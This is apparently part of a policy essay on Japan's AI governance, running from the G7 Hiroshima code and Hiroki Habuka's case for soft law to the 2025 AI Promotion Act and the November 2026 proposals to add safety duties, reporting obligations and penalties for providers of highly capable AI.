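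Habuka and Socol de la Osa were frank about the code's weaknesses. They wrote that it was not specific enough to be useful as guidance, and their main recommendations for a second version were these:

- Define an "advanced AI system". Nobody had agreed whether to go by computing power, training data or the kinds of input and output a model handles.
- List the common risks and sort systems by how much harm they could do, perhaps borrowing the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk.
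- Give companies standard formats for transparency reports and for reporting incidents.
- Set up certification for high-risk advanced systems, with repeated audits.
- Offer redress to people whom AI harms, and consider shifting the burden of proof in their favour.
- Limit how governments themselves use AI, and extend the code from developers to other companies and users.

Soft law cannot achieve all of this. Companies can agree to run complaints desks under a voluntary code, but only a legislature or a court can change who has to prove what in a lawsuit. The authors also observed that the worldwide trend was towards binding legislation, and Japan's own ruling party had suggested a law for the largest models that February.

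The G7 later adopted a common reporting format. Participating developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety incidents and how they manage risk. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* rates it above every other transparency initiative for its structure and its support from states and companies. But the leaders' attention moved on, and AI governance was mostly absent from their June 2025 summit in Canada, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) pointed out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

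### Is legal force the only difference?

Habuka's claim that the two groups differ little apart from legal force is partly wrong. The EU's law also differs in content, because it bans some uses of AI outright. He also noted in June 2023 that "risk-based", a term every G7 member accepts, has more than one meaning. The EU sorts systems into four classes by their purpose and users. The American framework has an organisation assess each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Two systems with the same purpose could therefore fall into one class in the EU and get quite different ratings in the United States.

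The more important objection is that guidelines lack legal force, which matters when a company refuses to follow them. Suppose a firm sells software that screens job applicants and declines to test it for bias. If the law requires testing, a regulator can order the test and fine the firm, but under guidelines alone an official can only ask again.

Habuka replied in February 2023 that the market and society would not accept the services of a large AI operator that governed itself badly. He had some evidence, since Japanese companies had abandoned AI projects because of public criticism, mostly about privacy, and not necessarily because they had broken any law. In 2024 he and Socol de la Osa added that companies may write the G7 code into their contracts, that courts may consider it when deciding liability, and that some companies will follow it because they expect regulation later. They conceded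 that soft law comes with "no guarantees or enforceability measures".

The reply is persuasive for a large, well-known company whose customers can leave, and Habuka limited it to operators with a large market and social impact. It is much less persuasive in the hiring case, because the firm's customers are employers, who may be satisfied, while the rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. Reputational pressure works only if people find out about a problem, and a company that refuses to test has no results to disclose.

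Lawsuits could fill some of that gap, but in February 2023 Habuka shared the METI panels' worry that nobody may be able to tell whose negligence caused the harm. The Product Liability Act makes claims easier but covers only physical objects, so it might apply to a robot and not to the program that runs it.

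## From a law without penalties to a proposal for them, 2025–2026

In the first half of 2024, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, both leaned towards binding rules for the most capable AI models. In February, five members of an LDP working group pointed out in a draft, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), that Europe, the United States and China were already turning to law for these "frontier" models. The Cabinet Office followed in May with the AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which has separate sections on when to use hard law and on developers of high-risk systems. Habuka later wrote that the party and the Cabinet Office had both recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose models that many other products rely on.

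A Cabinet Office expert panel, the AI Policy Study Group, then reached a different conclusion. In its draft of 26 December 2024, it proposed legal rules only where companies were unlikely to deal with a problem voluntarily, as Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reported. According to the panel's secretariat, the public sent 4,557 comments over four weeks, and the AI Governance Association was among the 38 organisations that responded.

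In the final interim report of 4 February 2025, the panel rejected regulating only the largest models. It proposed a central body for AI strategy and a legal basis for collecting information from companies, without sanctions. It also asked the government to keep studying what rules future risks might require, according to the report's official summary.

### Was 2024 an exception?

Habuka explained this reversal twice in early 2025, with different emphasis. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, he wrote that Japan was "hitting the brakes" and called the interim report a "marked departure from earlier proposals". In an interview on 21 March, published as CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), he said that Japan's policy had not changed dramatically since around 2016 and that the two documents of 2024 were the exception,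 probably because of developments in the EU and the United States.

These accounts are compatible, since Japan had only proposed rules in 2024 and never passed them. But Habuka's reasons for the retreat fit poorly with a steady policy. He mentioned the difficulty of testing advanced models, President Trump's repeal of the American executive order on AI, European worries about over-regulation, and the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024. Only the first concerns the risks of AI itself. If Japan proposed rules because of support for regulation abroad and retreated in 2025 because of doubts abroad, it was following its allies in both years.

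Habuka also argued that because AI makes inferences from large amounts of data using statistics and probability, it mostly amplifies dangers that already exist, and existing laws can deal with them. This argument works well for areas like lending, where a financial regulator already knows how to recognize unfair treatment, whether a person or a program turns down the applicant.

Punishing people after the fact works less well when AI greatly amplifies their ability to do harm. A court can punish someone who makes a biological weapon, but that is a poor safeguard if a model gives usable instructions to thousands of people. We can't tell how large the amplification will be from the fact that AI is statistical. Habuka noted this kind of risk in the interview, saying that the panel had listed easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the government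 had not yet explained how it would respond.

He was more critical of the panel's methods. He urged the government to move away from "closed, non-transparent discussions" and bring in people from a wide range of fields, in effect asking it to practise agile governance itself. The panel did take public comments, so it was not completely closed. Its members included someone from an association of consumer advisers, according to the panel's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), whereas METI's first study group had listed no consumer representative.

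Habuka raised a second problem, which became important in 2026. A company that answers the government's questions may attract criticism for what it discloses, while one that refuses escapes scrutiny. To make cooperation safer, he proposed that officials ask mainly about good practice, limit who sees sensitive answers and avoid using those answers to criticise companies.

### The AI Promotion Act as a cycle

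Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. That October, in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka described it as a framework for running a plan-do-check-act cycle throughout society.

- Plan: a headquarters led by the prime minister proposes an AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet adopts it.
- Do: the government supports research, data centres and training. Businesses use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, research bodies train specialists, and citizens try to understand the technology.
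- Check: the government follows trends in AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and considers countermeasures.
- Act: the government revises its plan, guidelines or laws, and gives companies guidance and advice.

A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working, in light of international trends and social and economic conditions, and to take any necessary measures. This provision is the Act's nearest equivalent to the outer loop of METI's model.

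The Act puts few burdens on companies. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but Habuka described this as a non-binding duty to make an effort, and the Act has no penalty for ignoring it. Companies still face penalties under other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

This makes the "check" step depend on companies' willingness to answer questions. Habuka had reason to expect that they would answer, since he agreed with his host in the March interview that Japanese companies tend to follow official encouragement. He worried that they were perhaps "too compliant". He noted that the panel had used this compliance as an argument against new regulation, because cautious companies might respond by avoiding AI altogether.

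He added that Japanese businesses dislike going to court and prefer to agree on a framework beforehand. That is a good reason to publish guidance, but it weakens the case he and Socol de la Osa made in 2024. They had counted on courts to give voluntary codes some force, which courts can't do much of if hardly anyone sues.

### Japan between the United States and the EU

In the October paper, Habuka also argued that Japan could be a "trusted nexus" for AI rules. Japan, like the United States, regulates AI sector by sector, and its business guidelines recommend much the same risk management and documentation that the EU requires by law for high-risk systems. Habuka contrasted Japan with an American government that wanted technological dominance and promoted its own values abroad, for example by calling for the removal of references to diversity and climate change from a federal risk framework.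 He wrote that Japan seeks interoperability between countries with different values.

Japan is a plausible go-between because it has something in common with both the United States and the EU. But Habuka's main example of success was the Hiroshima AI Process, which is voluntary and does not oblige either of them to accept a Japanese assessment.

Habuka explained the difference from Europe partly in cultural terms. The EU treats AI that evaluates people, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk and requires human oversight. He suggested that Europeans see AI strictly as a tool, while Japanese people are more comfortable with a "horizontal" relationship between humans and AI. In the interview he had linked this to robots in manga and to the old belief that animals, trees and stones have spirits.

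Quite a lot of evidence goes against this explanation. The Cabinet Office justified the Act partly by saying that many people in Japan were anxious about AI's risks and that the country lagged in developing and using it. We would expect the opposite in a robot-friendly culture. Habuka's own paper also shows how much Japanese law used to require human involvement. The review of rules that relied on people or paper eventually targeted 8,162 provisions, and the government had revised 7,983 of them by the end of May 2025. The law changed quickly because the government decided to change it, presumably not because Japanese beliefs about spirits had changed since 2021.

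European caution about hiring software needn't come from attitudes toward robots either, since someone who likes robots may still want a person to review a rejected job application. Japan's labour shortage, which Habuka also discussed, is a simpler explanation for the country's interest in automation.

Habuka described Japan's position amid the changes of 2025 as "consistent and stable". The sector-specific approach and the effort to remove obstacles to AI had both lasted. In July 2026 the Diet eased limits on using personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Habuka had written about a proposal of this kind in October and asked how anyone would ensure that companies used the data only for the permitted purpose. The government's view of binding rules for the most capable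 models was much less stable.

### The 2026 review

A new Cabinet Office working group met for the first time on 28 October 2026, less than fourteen months after the Act took full effect. It was to consider what the law should do about highly capable AI that people might misuse, or that might behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. Its chair was Joji Shishido, the constitutional lawyer who had been vice-chair of METI's study group.

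Three of the other six members, Tonomura, Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had helped write the LDP draft of February 2024 and had attended the meeting of the government's AI panels on the day of the interim report. 2024 looks less like an exception because several people who had worked on rules for frontier models stayed close to the policy throughout, though their presence doesn't show who influenced whom.

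At the first meeting, members criticised Article 16 of the Act, which lets the government gather information and give advice. One thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and that some disclosure might now need hard law. Another pointed out that Article 16 covers cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports these comments without naming the speakers.

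Another comment concerned a gap in the sector-specific approach. Sector laws mostly govern the use of AI, in a bank or a hospital for example, so they don't cover a company that is still developing or experimenting with a general model. Other members warned against putting every AI risk into one law, and feared that companies would become too cautious if they couldn't tell whether the rules applied to them.

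On 11 November the secretariat presented a draft intended to keep the law narrow. It classified AI systems by capability and risks by type, and proposed new hard law only for specified risks from highly capable systems. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The group also heard from six companies that day. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reports their views and the outline the group issued on 18 November.

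Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient, and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. It also asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal reporting duty. If Japan agreed, this would be a modest but practical example of the interoperability Habuka had long recommended. Google opposed duties that apply before a product's release, and wanted incident reports to be required only when serious damage had occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, a domestic company, worried that rules that didn't cover foreign suppliers would burden only their Japanese competitors.

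The review had some of the faults that Habuka had criticised in 2025. The group's seven members were academics, lawyers, a company chief executive and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. None came from a consumer body. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI. A separate working group was meanwhile reviewing the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business, and its secretariat's papers stayed private at all three meetings, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026). Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders little chance to contribute to the rules.

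### What the amendment would do

The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. It planned to finalise the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press story in Tuoi Tre News. Together, the two November outlines would change the Act as follows.

| | Act as passed in 2025 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
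| Safety | No specific precautions required | Providers of highly capable AI must take safeguards |
| Information | Government may investigate and ask for cooperation | Providers must report serious incidents and answer official requests |
| Government powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking a reporting duty or disobeying an order |

The safeguards would include making models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Providers would also have to stop their systems from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers, according to the Chinese site IT Home, which relayed a Kyodo report. The duties would apply to companies that offer such services to a certain number of users in Japan, wherever they are based. People who only use AI would face no penalties. The working group was also reluctant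 to impose the same duties on companies that build someone else's model into their own products.

The government has not decided how capable a system must be to fall under the law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's threshold for frontier models is 10²⁶. A member of Shishido's group argued that the computing power needed to train a capable model would fall over time, so Japan should also measure what a model can do.

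Suppose a foreign company's model helps an attacker shut down a Japanese hospital. Under the 2025 Act, officials can ask the company what happened and give it advice. Under the proposal, the company would have to report the incident. If officials found its safeguards inadequate, they would recommend improvements, and order them if the company ignored the recommendation. The company would face a penalty if it disobeyed the order or broke its reporting duty, but not for poor safeguards alone.

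The working group called these penalties "indirect" and rejected direct punishment for developing or using AI. Under one passage in its outline, a company would also face a penalty for ignoring a recommendation, but according to both the group's list of legal provisions and Kyodo's later account, a penalty would come only after an order.

The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. The Jiji Press story and the relayed Kyodo report give neither figure, and the outline of 18 November listed no amounts. If Faisal is right, the maximum fine would be below California's $1 million and far below the EU's, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide sales.

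The proposal resembles the fines for uncooperative companies in METI's 2022 model. But the amendment, as outlined, has no equivalent of the strict liability and victim compensation that METI combined with those fines.

A second panel, also under Shishido, is working on liability. Its twelve experts held their first meeting on 24 November and aim to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Their main example is an AI agent that buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Current law doesn't make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer should pay in such cases. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister, told them he wanted to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility". The panel is also considering how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and plans to settle its basic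 approach to regulation by the end of 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). METI's study group had warned about gaps in liability in 2020, so the government has been slow on a part of agile governance that matters a great deal to victims.

### Did soft law fail, or did the system revise itself?

Shishido's working group wrote that the government had carried out inquiries under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated, but it named neither the inquiries nor the businesses. This is the most direct evidence against relying on voluntary cooperation, and it is close to Habuka's fear that companies could escape scrutiny by refusing to answer. Habuka had wanted to make cooperation less risky. The working group also proposed protecting trade secrets, but it wanted to make refusal punishable as well.

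The finding doesn't disprove Habuka's claim that Japanese companies comply readily, because the companies that refused may have been foreign. But Jiji Press reported that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when it drafted the duties. If soft law works because Japanese companies are used to following their government's advice, there is little reason to expect it to work on American companies that aren't used to following that advice.

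The other reading is that the system did what its designers intended. The Act required the government to gather information and review the law. The government tried, found it couldn't get some of the information, and drafted stronger powers. Habuka had included changes to the law in the "act" step of his cycle, and METI's reports had never ruled out sanctions. As Habuka reported in his CSIS paper on the interim report, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba had told the Diet in early 2025 that the government would start with guidance and take stronger measures if guidance proved insufficient.

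Supporters of this reading could count almost any change as proof of agility, so it is more convincing if somebody said beforehand what would justify binding rules. The AI Policy Study Group did so in December 2024, when it reserved legal rules for problems that companies would not handle voluntarily. Both readings are therefore right about the reporting duties, because soft law failed to get information from some companies, and the government noticed and responded fairly quickly.

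The working group based its case for compulsory safeguards on different evidence: growing fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks and terrorism, the limits of existing law, and the duties already in force in the EU and California. It did not point to companies that had neglected their safeguards. Its reasons may well be sufficient, but they come more from new dangers and foreign laws than from anything the government learned by administering the Act.

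The safeguards would also depart further from Habuka's account of Japanese enforcement. In October 2025 he wrote that European authorities can act when a company fails to follow a required process, while Japanese enforcement ultimately depends on whether harm has occurred. Under the amendment, Japanese officials could order a provider to improve its safeguards before any harm occurred.

The change is still narrow. The working group wrote that a general law covering all AI risks would be inappropriate and that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change. Ministries also continue to use soft law elsewhere. In draft rules on intellectual property, for example, the government urges AI companies to disclose how they collect training data but does not legally require them to, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.
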